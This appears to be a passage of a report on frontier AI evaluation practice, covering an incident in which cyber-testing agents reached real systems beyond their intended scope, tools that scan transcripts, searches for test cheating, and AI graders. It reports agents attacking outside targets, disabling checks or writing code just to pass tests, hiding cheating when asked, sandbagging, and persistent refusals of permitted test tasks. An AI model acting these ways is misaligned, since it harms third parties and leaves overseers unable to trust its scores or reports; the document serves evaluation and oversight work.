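Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded incidents in a combined 44 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts behind, and later agents found and used them, which is a safety problem as well as a measurement problem.

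No agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. AISI had turned on internet access because real attackers have it, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters for a similar reason. Good elicitation was part of the cause. To see the most a model can do, testers give it powerful tools and few restrictions, which also allow it to do the most damage.

In a number of runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. That error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, since that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

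Preventing this takes several kinds of knowledge, and an expert at breaking into networks may not have all of them:

- A generalist can have a person solve the challenge by the intended route before any model tries it, which should expose faulty instructions.
- Network engineers can limit an agent to the few websites it needs, so that it can download a tool without being able to contact strangers.
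- Someone familiar with the behavior of recent models has to decide when an old safety assumption has expired. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

AISI also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The incident began on July 25, but AISI discovered it three days later, through general security monitoring. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

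AI tools can help with some of this. AISI described an exercise earlier that month in which its engineers used frontier models to look for wrong settings in its research platform. Such a search probably wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the internet access was deliberate and a person had to realize that allowing it had become a bad decision.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, says the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC, which allowed the institute to resume most of its testing. Weak containment had disrupted its most important cyber tests for about two months, while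 models were improving quickly. A smaller institute without a security team or a national cyber agency to call on might have taken longer to fix the problem, or might not have noticed it.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In October, US agencies led by the cyber defense agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

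Newer models may be harder to contain even as their capabilities become easier to elicit. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In another experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

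Tighter restrictions can also produce false negatives, because an agent that can no longer download a tool a real attacker would have may fail a challenge it could otherwise solve. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. To make that case, staff have to know which tools an attacker would use and whether testers could install them in advance.

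AISI combined automated scanning of the 122 transcripts with manual expert analysis to establish what had happened in July. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

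## AI tools that read test records: how they work and what they have found

A pass rate can hide refusals, crashed tools, answers copied from the internet and setup errors such as the faulty router on Zero Energy, so evaluators have to read transcripts before trusting a score.

Evaluators can't read every test record. UK AISI's study of nine models on hacking tasks produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If 10,000 words were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years. Newer tests produce much longer records. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an AI agent tried to write a machine-learning paper, delegating most of the work to other agents. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person roughly 650 hours to read. Much of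 that reading requires people who know the subject, and they are scarce.

Evaluators therefore use scanners to decide what to read. UK AISI developed one widely used tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. Its simplest scanners search for fixed text such as "command not found". Others send each transcript to an AI model along with a question in plain English. One example question, from Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, is whether a misconfigured environment stopped the agent from completing its task. The model answers yes or no and explains why, citing messages from the transcript so that a person can check the answer. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool also comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, missing tools and signs that a model recognized it was being tested. Writing a basic scanner takes a few lines of code and requires no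 knowledge of hacking or biology.

Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, lets users explore transcripts interactively with an AI model's help. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Princeton team behind the CORE-Bench leaderboard ran Docent on 21,730 attempts by AI agents and found a bug that had leaked test data to one agent. AISI's newer tool, Transect, builds on Scout and shows one long run on a single timeline, with token use, messages from human operators and activity labels from AI models.

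### Seven steps, from a low score to a count of refusals

Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND, recommend seven steps for analyzing transcripts. They illustrate the steps with the unexpectedly low hacking score described earlier, which came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles.

1. State the purpose. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether anything had made the scores invalid. Answering that meant first learning how the test worked, including its scoring rules, its tools and its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
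2. Put the transcripts in a database. They removed incomplete runs, checked that each model had made the same number of attempts and ended up with 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some by hand. In several low-scoring attempts, the agent had refused key steps or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that used other words.
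4. Narrow the question. "Is this result valid?" became "Are the failures due to refusals?" They also listed signs to look for, such as apologies or drifting into unrelated activity.
5. Build the scanner. They asked an AI model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, or a persistent refusal. At first, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.
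6. Validate the scanner. They compared its labels with a person's.
7. Use the results. They counted refusals by model. An evaluator could also rerun the refused tasks or test statistically whether refusals predict failure.

People matter most in the third step, reading transcripts, and the sixth, validating the scanner. Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to skip the reading, and they suggest choosing transcripts that look odd, such as a success in very few steps or a failure on an easy task by a model that solved hard ones. One careful person can label something objective, such as whether a tool call worked, but subjective judgements need several people, ideally ones who haven't seen the scanner's answers. Specialized topics often need domain experts.

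The refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real refusals the scanner caught with the share of its flags that were right. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model but attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model produced it. A researcher labeled the validation set directly, which seems reasonable because most refusals are obvious.

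Dubois and colleagues made a more questionable change after reviewing the results. They expanded the avoidance category to include cases where a model abandoned a puzzle, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. Sometimes such a claim is correct. AISI later ran a hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, and a scanner with this definition could have recorded an honest report of the fault as a refusal. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the puzzle can be solved, which takes either a working solution or a person able to produce one.

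### What AISI found by reading and by counting

For its study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

Staff first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noticed most of the important faults. They then used automated checks to measure how common the faults were.

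| Fault | What staff noticed by reading | What automated checks added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outright refusal | Models B4 and B5 declined tasks or mentioned policy violations | B4 did not engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and 31% of B5's transcripts contained a policy flag |
| Giving up | A1, B2 and B3 stopped trying after a while | In failed attempts, 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions |
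| Too few tool calls | B2 and B3 needed frequent prompting to continue | B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages |
| Unused reasoning mode | Some models seldom used it | A3 and A4 spent few tokens on reasoning, though staff had set it to "high" |

The most serious fault was B4's refusals. A count of messages revealed their extent. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried, but an official who saw only the pass rate would have had no reason to doubt that figure.

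Only the second row of the table needed an AI scanner. Message counts, token counts and keyword searches were enough for the other rows, so a generalist with basic programming skills could have done most of this work. None of it shows how many more tasks B4 would have solved without the refusals. Finding that out would mean rerunning the tests with a set-up that avoids them.

AISI used GPT-4.1 to scan ten failed attempts by each model, which cost only about £30 per question. At that rate, asking one question of all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100. AISI first tried scanning whole transcripts, but found that scanning one message at a time was more reliable. It checked the scanner's answers only by looking at some examples, and acknowledges that statistical validation would have been better.

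### CAISI's search for cheating

Cheating raises a score, whereas refusals lower it. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool that gave three AI models the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The rubric also had an "other" category for unlisted methods. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 for anything it flagged, and CAISI counted cases where the average was at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

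| Test | How models cheated | Attempts that succeeded by cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

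These rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages, and the models differed widely. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from five attempts, out of about 2,500, that succeeded by cheating. All five were by OpenAI's o4-mini, which puts that model's rate at 1%, and CAISI found no such cases in the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models discovered the same loopholes in particular tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, sent a server a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

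Spot checks would probably have missed most of this. If 0.3% of attempts involve successful cheating, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has an 86% chance of seeing none. That is a good reason to use scanners even when they are imperfect.

The search still depended on expert work. Puzzle designers hide flags in many places, and the reviewer models kept mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models became significantly more reliable once they had write-ups and solution files from people who understood the puzzles. Cybench includes these because its puzzles come from past competitions, but a government that commissions a secret test has to get someone to write them.

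People also have to decide what counts as cheating. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told models not to look up additional information about a flaw. Its staff changed this rule after realizing that it would forbid downloading the target program's source code, which human researchers often do. Clearer rules also reduced false flags.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it at least once, and none succeeded. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts whether or not they worked. An automated monitor found cheating in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, with three other models in between, according to The Decoder. These rates are higher than CAISI's, but the two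 institutes counted different things, so the difference doesn't show that cheating has increased since CAISI's search.

Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcript. The models in AISI's study did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

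Cheating can make a headline result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, outside the range where METR considers the test reliable.

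A better scanner might find more of the cheating, but evaluators would still have to decide which figure to use. Some shortcuts show a real skill, as when a model breaks into the scoring software instead of solving the intended task. Whether that skill matters depends on the threat the test is meant to represent, so the decision needs a security specialist as well as a measurement specialist.

### How accurate scanners are

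Mohl and colleagues ran the most informative test of scanner accuracy published in 2026. They built four scanners to find faults in tests of AI agents and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared the results with people's judgements on transcripts they had not used to develop the scanners.

| Fault | Real cases caught by GPT-5.4 | Real cases caught by Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 flags that were right | Sonnet 4.6 flags that were right |
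| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 39% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| Answer too easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

Mohl and colleagues' scanners had F1 scores from 0.14 to 0.74, far below the 0.998 of Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because refusals are easier to spot than most faults, and Mohl and colleagues wanted scanners to work across very different tests and made little effort to optimize them. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. Even so, a generalist can't assume a scanner that works well on one fault or test will work well on another.

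Error messages are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which ones indicate a broken tool. On CORE-Bench, for example, the designers deliberately leave out software packages because installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a fault, and about five in six of its flags for broken tools were wrong. The 74% in the table is also very uncertain, because people confirmed only ten cases of broken tools in the whole sample.

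Many of the scanners' other mistakes also happened because they lacked information about how a test was supposed to work. In simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-5.4 misclassified ordinary remarks between customer and agent as leaking the answers. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript because the tasks require models to look for hidden information. Someone who had read the instructions for these tests could correct such mistakes without being a scientist or a hacker.

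Other cases would be hard for a generalist. In one CVE-Bench transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 broke in with a secret key that it seemed to remember from its training data. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could classify this as cheating or as a fair use of public knowledge. A penetration tester could at least say whether a real attacker would probably know the key.

The human labels have weaknesses too. On the final test, the graders could see the scanners' answers, which may have influenced them. They also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault. Mohl and colleagues think a scanner optimized for one test might outperform human graders.

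Scanners may do better at finding misbehavior than at finding design faults. METR (2025) reports that its best monitors scored 0.96 for detecting attempts to game the scoring and 0.91 for detecting sandbagging. These numbers are the probability that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a random bad transcript than to a random clean one. METR prompted models to show some of the behavior in the dataset, and prompted behavior may be easier to detect than sandbagging that a model is trying to hide. Even a good monitor can create a lot of work. With a false-positive rate of 5%, for example, it would wrongly flag 300 of 6,000 clean transcripts.

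Some evaluators run a scanner several times or use several models, which can help because different models make different mistakes. In Mohl and colleagues' test, counting a flag from either model caught 78% of the broken tools, though most of the flags were still false. But agreement doesn't show that the results are right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. When Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each step of the paper-writing run five times, all five labels matched for about 82% of the steps. They caution that only a comparison with something independent, such as experts' labels, could show whether the labels were correct.

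AI tools can also find faults in specialist tests. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together exactly identified 83.3% of the known flaws in a set of computational biology tasks, using only the task definitions. One of the five, Gemini 3.0 Flash, produced 114 findings but identified fewer than half of the known flaws. Someone still had to check which findings were real, and checking a biology test will often require a biologist.

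### What the unflagged transcripts may hide

People usually check the transcripts that a scanner flags, so false alarms waste time but rarely distort the final result. Missed faults are more dangerous because nobody looks at them. To estimate how many there are, an institute has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

Suppose a scanner leaves 6,000 transcripts unflagged, and staff read 300 of them and find no faults. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contained a fault, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the institute can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a fault, but that could still be 60 transcripts. Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts read gives a quick approximation of this upper bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would mean reading about 3,000.

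At 40 minutes each, even the 300 transcripts would take one person five weeks.

A scanner can miss a large share of faults even when few of the transcripts it leaves unflagged contain one. If it had correctly flagged 60 cases and missed another 60, it would have caught only half. Properly measuring the share it catches takes many confirmed faults. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 would give a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points for a scanner that catches 85%. If one transcript in ten contains the fault, finding 100 cases by hand means reading about 1,000 transcripts.

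The calculation also assumes that readers recognize every fault they see. If they recognize 80% and find none in 300 transcripts, there could still be about 75 faults among the 6,000. If they recognize only 20%, as might happen when generalists look for biological mistakes, there could be about 300. In theory, reading more transcripts can make up for this, but not if the readers can't recognize a certain kind of mistake at all.

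The sample should also cover many different tasks. A broken task can spoil every attempt at it, so 300 transcripts from ten tasks in a set of 71 reveal little about the other 61. The institute also has to repeat the work whenever it changes the AI model that does the scanning, because Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole set-up again after such a change.

Some faults in a test can't be found by reading the transcripts. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models the answers to some tasks, the models often ignored the answers and tried to solve the tasks honestly, so those transcripts contained little sign that the test was compromised. A mistake in the scoring software may not appear in a transcript either.

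It is also risky to conclude that a model can't do something because a scanner never detected it. In Pilditch and colleagues' example, the scanner labelled only two of the agent's 580 main steps "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely come up with ideas, or the scanner, which could give each step only one main label, may have missed ideas that came up during other work.

### What a generalist can catch

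Nobody seems to have compared what domain experts find in a set of transcripts with what generalists using scanners find in the same set, so the division in the table is an inference from the studies above.

| Fault | Can a generalist with these tools catch it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Yes | Refusals are usually explicit, and message counts reveal repeated ones |
| Broken tools | Usually | Errors are easy to find, but the generalist needs documentation to know which ones are deliberate |
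| Known kinds of cheating | Usually | A scanner can compare the transcript with a reference solution that an expert has written |
| New kinds of cheating | Sometimes | A scanner may notice an unusual solution, but a specialist may have to judge whether it is legitimate |
| Subtly wrong approach | Rarely | The work looks competent to anyone who doesn't know the field |
| Near success | Rarely | Someone has to know how hard the missing step is |
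| Unrealistic task | Rarely | The transcript may look perfectly normal |

The PCR test from earlier shows why a subtly wrong approach is hard to catch. Suppose a model correctly recommends lowering the sticking temperature to 55°C, but also tells the student to leave out the magnesium. The copying enzyme needs magnesium, so the gel would still be blank. A scanner that looks for the temperature in the answer key would find it and report nothing wrong. A more capable scanner might flag the missing magnesium, but a generalist would have no independent way to tell whether the flag was correct. The next section covers how well AI models grade specialist answers.

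A failed run can understate a model's ability, for example when the model breaks into the right machine but runs out of tokens while looking for the flag. A generalist could use a scanner to find out how far the model got, but would need an expert to judge how much the remaining step matters.

An unrealistic task may leave no sign of a problem in the transcript. For example, if a test network lacks the defenses that real companies use, the transcript of a successful attack on it shows no errors, refusals or cheating.

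The tools can still help specialists do much more in the time they have. Transect includes instructions for AI coding assistants to find unclear category definitions and prepare questions for experts, who can then improve the definitions before anyone runs the scanner. Scanners can also help choose what the experts read. A biologist with 20 hours could read about 30 transcripts of 10,000 words each. A sensible selection would include the successes that differ most from the reference solution, the failures that came closest to succeeding, and some random transcripts that no scanner had flagged.

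## Can AI graders or AI-assisted non-experts replace expert judgement?

A test that asks for a number or a hidden flag can be scored automatically, but many important questions in biology and chemistry have no such answer. A model might give a student 300 words of advice about a failed PCR, and someone has to decide whether the advice is good. If AI models can judge this as well as biologists, a testing institute needs biologists mainly to write the questions and the marking guidance. Otherwise, it needs them every time it tests a new model.

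### How an automated grader works

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe the method AISI used before its renaming in February 2025. An expert writes each question along with guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. An AI model then grades the tested model's answer, using a prompt that contains the question, the guidance, the answer and some general rules. The grader reasons step by step before giving one of four grades: correct, partly correct, incorrect or no answer. The last grade is for refusals, so AISI could distinguish them from incorrect answers.

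One rule requires the grader to treat the guidance as exhaustive and not to use outside information when marking an answer correct. This makes the grades more consistent, but they then depend heavily on the expert who wrote the guidance. If the guidance mentions only the temperature, the model that correctly recommends 55°C but tells the student to leave out the magnesium could earn full marks. The prompt also instructs the grader to fail answers that are "critically misleading", but this helps only if the grader can recognise that the enzyme needs magnesium. A current model probably can, but it might miss an equivalent error about an obscure virology method.

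AISI usually revised its questions and guidance two or three times after people or AI systems had tried to answer the questions. Experts, typically with PhDs, then graded a sample of answers, and staff adjusted the AI grader to match the experts' grades. A grader that works well on a weak model's answers may fail on a stronger model's, so when AISI tested a new model, it typically had experts grade 50 of the model's answers for each set of questions. An institute with ten sets would need experts to grade 500 answers, about a week's work at five minutes each.

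### How much agreement is enough

Suppose two biologists, Ana and Ben, mark the same 100 answers to PCR questions as right or wrong. Each passes 30. They agree on 88 answers, passing 24 and failing 64. An AI grader passes 33 answers and agrees with Ana on 85.

Replacing Ben with the grader would change little, because the grader disagrees with Ana only slightly more often than Ben does. This is true even though 85% agreement sounds poor for a test that might delay a model's release. If Ana and Ben had agreed on 98 answers, the same 85% would suggest that the grader was missing something both biologists could see.

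Raw agreement can also make a useless grader look good. A grader that failed every answer would agree with Ana 70% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben would agree on 58% of answers by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so their kappa is 0.30 / 0.42, or 0.71. The grader has a kappa of 0.65 with Ana, and the grader that fails every answer has a kappa of 0.

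A high agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model gives 50 answers and experts pass five. A grader that passes two of those five and fails everything else agrees with the experts 94% of the time, but it scores the model at 4% instead of 10%.

An automated grader also saves less expert time than you might expect. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 further answers and passes 33% of them. On the 100 answers that Ana also marked, its pass rate was three points higher than hers, so the corrected score is 30%. Because the correction is based on only 100 answers, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Using Ana's 100 marks alone would give a margin of 9 points. Better statistical methods can reduce the margin somewhat, but the main way to get a precise score is to use a grader that rarely disagrees with the expert.

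AISI measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report typical values between 0.75 and 0.90. Most of that range meets a common rule of thumb that 0.8 is good enough for firm conclusions. However, they don't report the alpha between two experts, and experts can disagree as badly as the three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help.

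### AI graders against biologists

In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score 11 models on laboratory protocols. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader matched human experts, but the team wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared non-experts and AI models with experts on 48 of the biology questions from that project. Three doctoral-level biologists had scored an answer to each question, and the researchers treated their average as the correct score. Three research assistants, who had taken at most an introductory college biology course, and five AI models graded the same answers with the same rubrics and no web search. The table shows how far each was from the biologists'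 average, as a share of the scale.

| Grader | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 17.5% |
| Non-experts without AI | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% |

GPT-4.1's advantage over the non-experts shrank to 1.5 percentage points in the strictest statistical test and was not significant. It still graded at least about as well as they did, for less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or assist non-experts. That recommendation is fairly modest, because a government would want to know whether the grader can replace a biologist. Judging that would require knowing how far one biologist's scores typically are from the other two's, which the comparison doesn't include.

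All 48 answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. GPT-4.1 is much more capable, so it could probably recognize many of Mistral's mistakes. A government institute usually tests the newest models, which may be at least as capable as its grader. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a grader would judge those models' answers.

The results offer a generalist some practical lessons. The choice of grading model mattered a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than people who knew almost no biology, though its error fell to 15.5% when it checked one rubric item at a time. Asking an AI model to improve the experts' rubric was risky. GPT-4.1's error changed little on the biology questions but rose from 9.8% to 43.6% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

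Graders can also be consistent without being right, so running one several times can't show whether it agrees with an expert. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) compared ChatGPT's marks with a human specialist's on answers from a medical course. Five grading sessions were enough to make ChatGPT's marks acceptably consistent with one another. But they averaged more than a point below the specialist's on a ten-point scale, and the two agreed poorly on individual answers. Newer models may agree with experts more closely.

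### Biases and planted errors

AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, published in July 2025, lists some known biases of automated graders. These graders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and can prefer answers that are longer, have a particular style or contain certain keywords. AISI concludes that evaluators need to test a grader on the specific task they want it for.

The paper behind that post, *Skewed Score* by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), shows how to do this while testing the models themselves. An expert and the grader score the same answers, and a statistical model then estimates what influenced the scores. The simplest version is

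φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

where φ is an underlying quality score and "grader" is +1 for the AI and −1 for the human. The gap between the two graders is then 2β₁. Evaluators can add terms for the length of an answer and the model that wrote it. A further term for each combination of grader and model shows whether the grader favors its own family.

That last term is important because favoritism is harder to correct than harshness. If a grader takes a point off every model, the ranking stays the same and evaluators can add the point back. If it favors models from its own family, it may rank the wrong model first. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real graders are. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no evidence that AISI's graders favored their own outputs.

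Another way to test an AI grader is to change an answer in a way that should have a known effect on its grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that automates this. Some changes, such as extra blank lines or a paraphrase, should not affect the grade. Others rewrite the answer so that it clearly deserves the opposite grade. The RAND team tried the tool on graders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta across four benchmarks, and no grader was reliable on all of them.

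The most relevant benchmark for governments is FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security and public safety. When the tool rewrote answers to reverse the correct verdict, the graders gave the new verdict only 50% of the time on average, with individual graders between 30% and 70%. Each test used ten answers, so the true rates could be quite different, but the result is worrying because a grader's basic job is to understand what an answer says.

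Dev and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their further conclusion that formatting changes hurt graders' performance more than wording changes do. On student essays, graders gave the expected score only 38% of the time when the tool had changed nothing, and between 35% and 53% of the time after it had changed the formatting, so formatting can't explain much of the error there. It may have caused some errors on HarmBench, where graders gave the expected score 68% of the time for unchanged answers and between 50% and 62% of the time after formatting changes.

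For tests of AI agents, the tool planted violations in 16 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of them, while each of the other graders missed two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts to make them realistic, mainly because safety training interfered with the AI model that was supposed to plant the violations.

A panel of graders may be no more accurate than a single grader. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how strongly graders' errors are correlated, separately from how accurate each grader is. In RAND's agent tests, the best panel of three graders was right 90.6% of the time,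 the same as the best single grader.

### Non-experts with AI help

A generalist could grade the answers with an AI model's help, instead of leaving the grading to the model. Researchers have studied several ways for people to judge answers they couldn't have produced. In debate, two advisers argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. In critique, an AI model points out possible flaws in an answer.

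Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tested people on questions about stories they had not read. Judges who heard a debate chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

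The judges in those experiments lacked information, not expertise. A debater could quote the relevant sentence from the story, and any careful reader could understand it. But a quotation from a virology paper may not help someone who doesn't know why the method it describes would fail. A 2024 Google DeepMind study used weaker AI models in place of human judges and found a similar limit. Debate beat direct answering when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks without that gap in information.

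AI critiques have also helped, but mostly people who already knew the subject. OpenAI reported in 2024 that programmers working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The study doesn't show whether people who can't read code could also reject these false alarms.

More recent work is a little closer to specialist questions. In a 2025 experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, people's judgements were about 10% more accurate after they heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after they heard one. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results are less encouraging for assisted judging, since novices using models often scored below the best model alone.

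Adding a generalist to an AI grader might make the grading worse. In RAND's figures, the non-experts' average error was 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1, so a non-expert would help only if they could tell which of GPT-4.1's grades to overrule. No published study seems to have tested whether generalists with AI help can grade open-ended answers about dangerous capabilities as well as specialists do.

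A quiz with known answers is also easier to judge than a government test, because one of the two options is always correct and an adviser is always arguing for it. On a government test, a model may write a long protocol with one mistake, and there may be no second adviser who has noticed it. A sandbagging model might not point out the mistake either. Secrecy can also be a problem, because a full debate about whether a weapons protocol works would give the judge information that few people should have.

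Even the best quiz result may not be accurate enough for deciding whether a model has just crossed a threshold. A judge who is right 88% of the time would misjudge about seven of the sixty PCR answers, though that error rate is tolerable for comparing two models.

### Wrong answer keys

Experts make mistakes too, and some of their mistakes end up in answer keys. In July 2025, the research lab FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. It had checked the answers with an AI literature-search tool and human experts. In a later review by the exam's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to a set of biology, chemistry and health questions.

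The makers probably raised the error rate by keeping questions that leading AI models had failed to answer. If the answer key was wrong, a model that gave the right answer counted as failing, so the question stayed in.

Wrong answer keys usually make a model look less capable than it is. If 29% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 71%, and one that answers 60% correctly would score about 43%. But a wrong key can give a model credit for repeating a popular misconception, especially if the question's writer believed it.

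By 2026, models were finding some of these errors. On TheoPhysEval, an October 2026 test of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right. Several of those were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

This suggests that institutes should still rely on experts, even though the experts' keys were wrong and a model did better, because it took people who understood the physics to confirm that the model was right. A generalist who saw a model disagree with the key would have had to choose which to believe. Always believing the key would have understated the model's ability, and the test would have been pointless if the generalist simply accepted every answer the model gave.

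Physics calculations are also easier to settle than many questions in biology, because physicists can check the algebra line by line. Virologists who disagree about whether a protocol would work may need to run an experiment, which may be slow, expensive or too dangerous.

### What Amazon's uplift trial left to specialists

The Amazon and Nemesys Insights trial shows how much expert judgement a thorough risk assessment can involve. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 teams of non-experts and set criteria in advance for deciding whether the model had made a material difference. Most of these criteria, though not all, required an expert to apply them.

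| Question | Who or what answered it |
| --- | --- |
| Did the model give technical instructions? | Keyword matching |
| Were the instructions as good as an experienced PhD-level teacher's? | Specialists, on a four-point scale |
| Were the steps accurate, complete and likely to work? | At least two technical specialists per plan |
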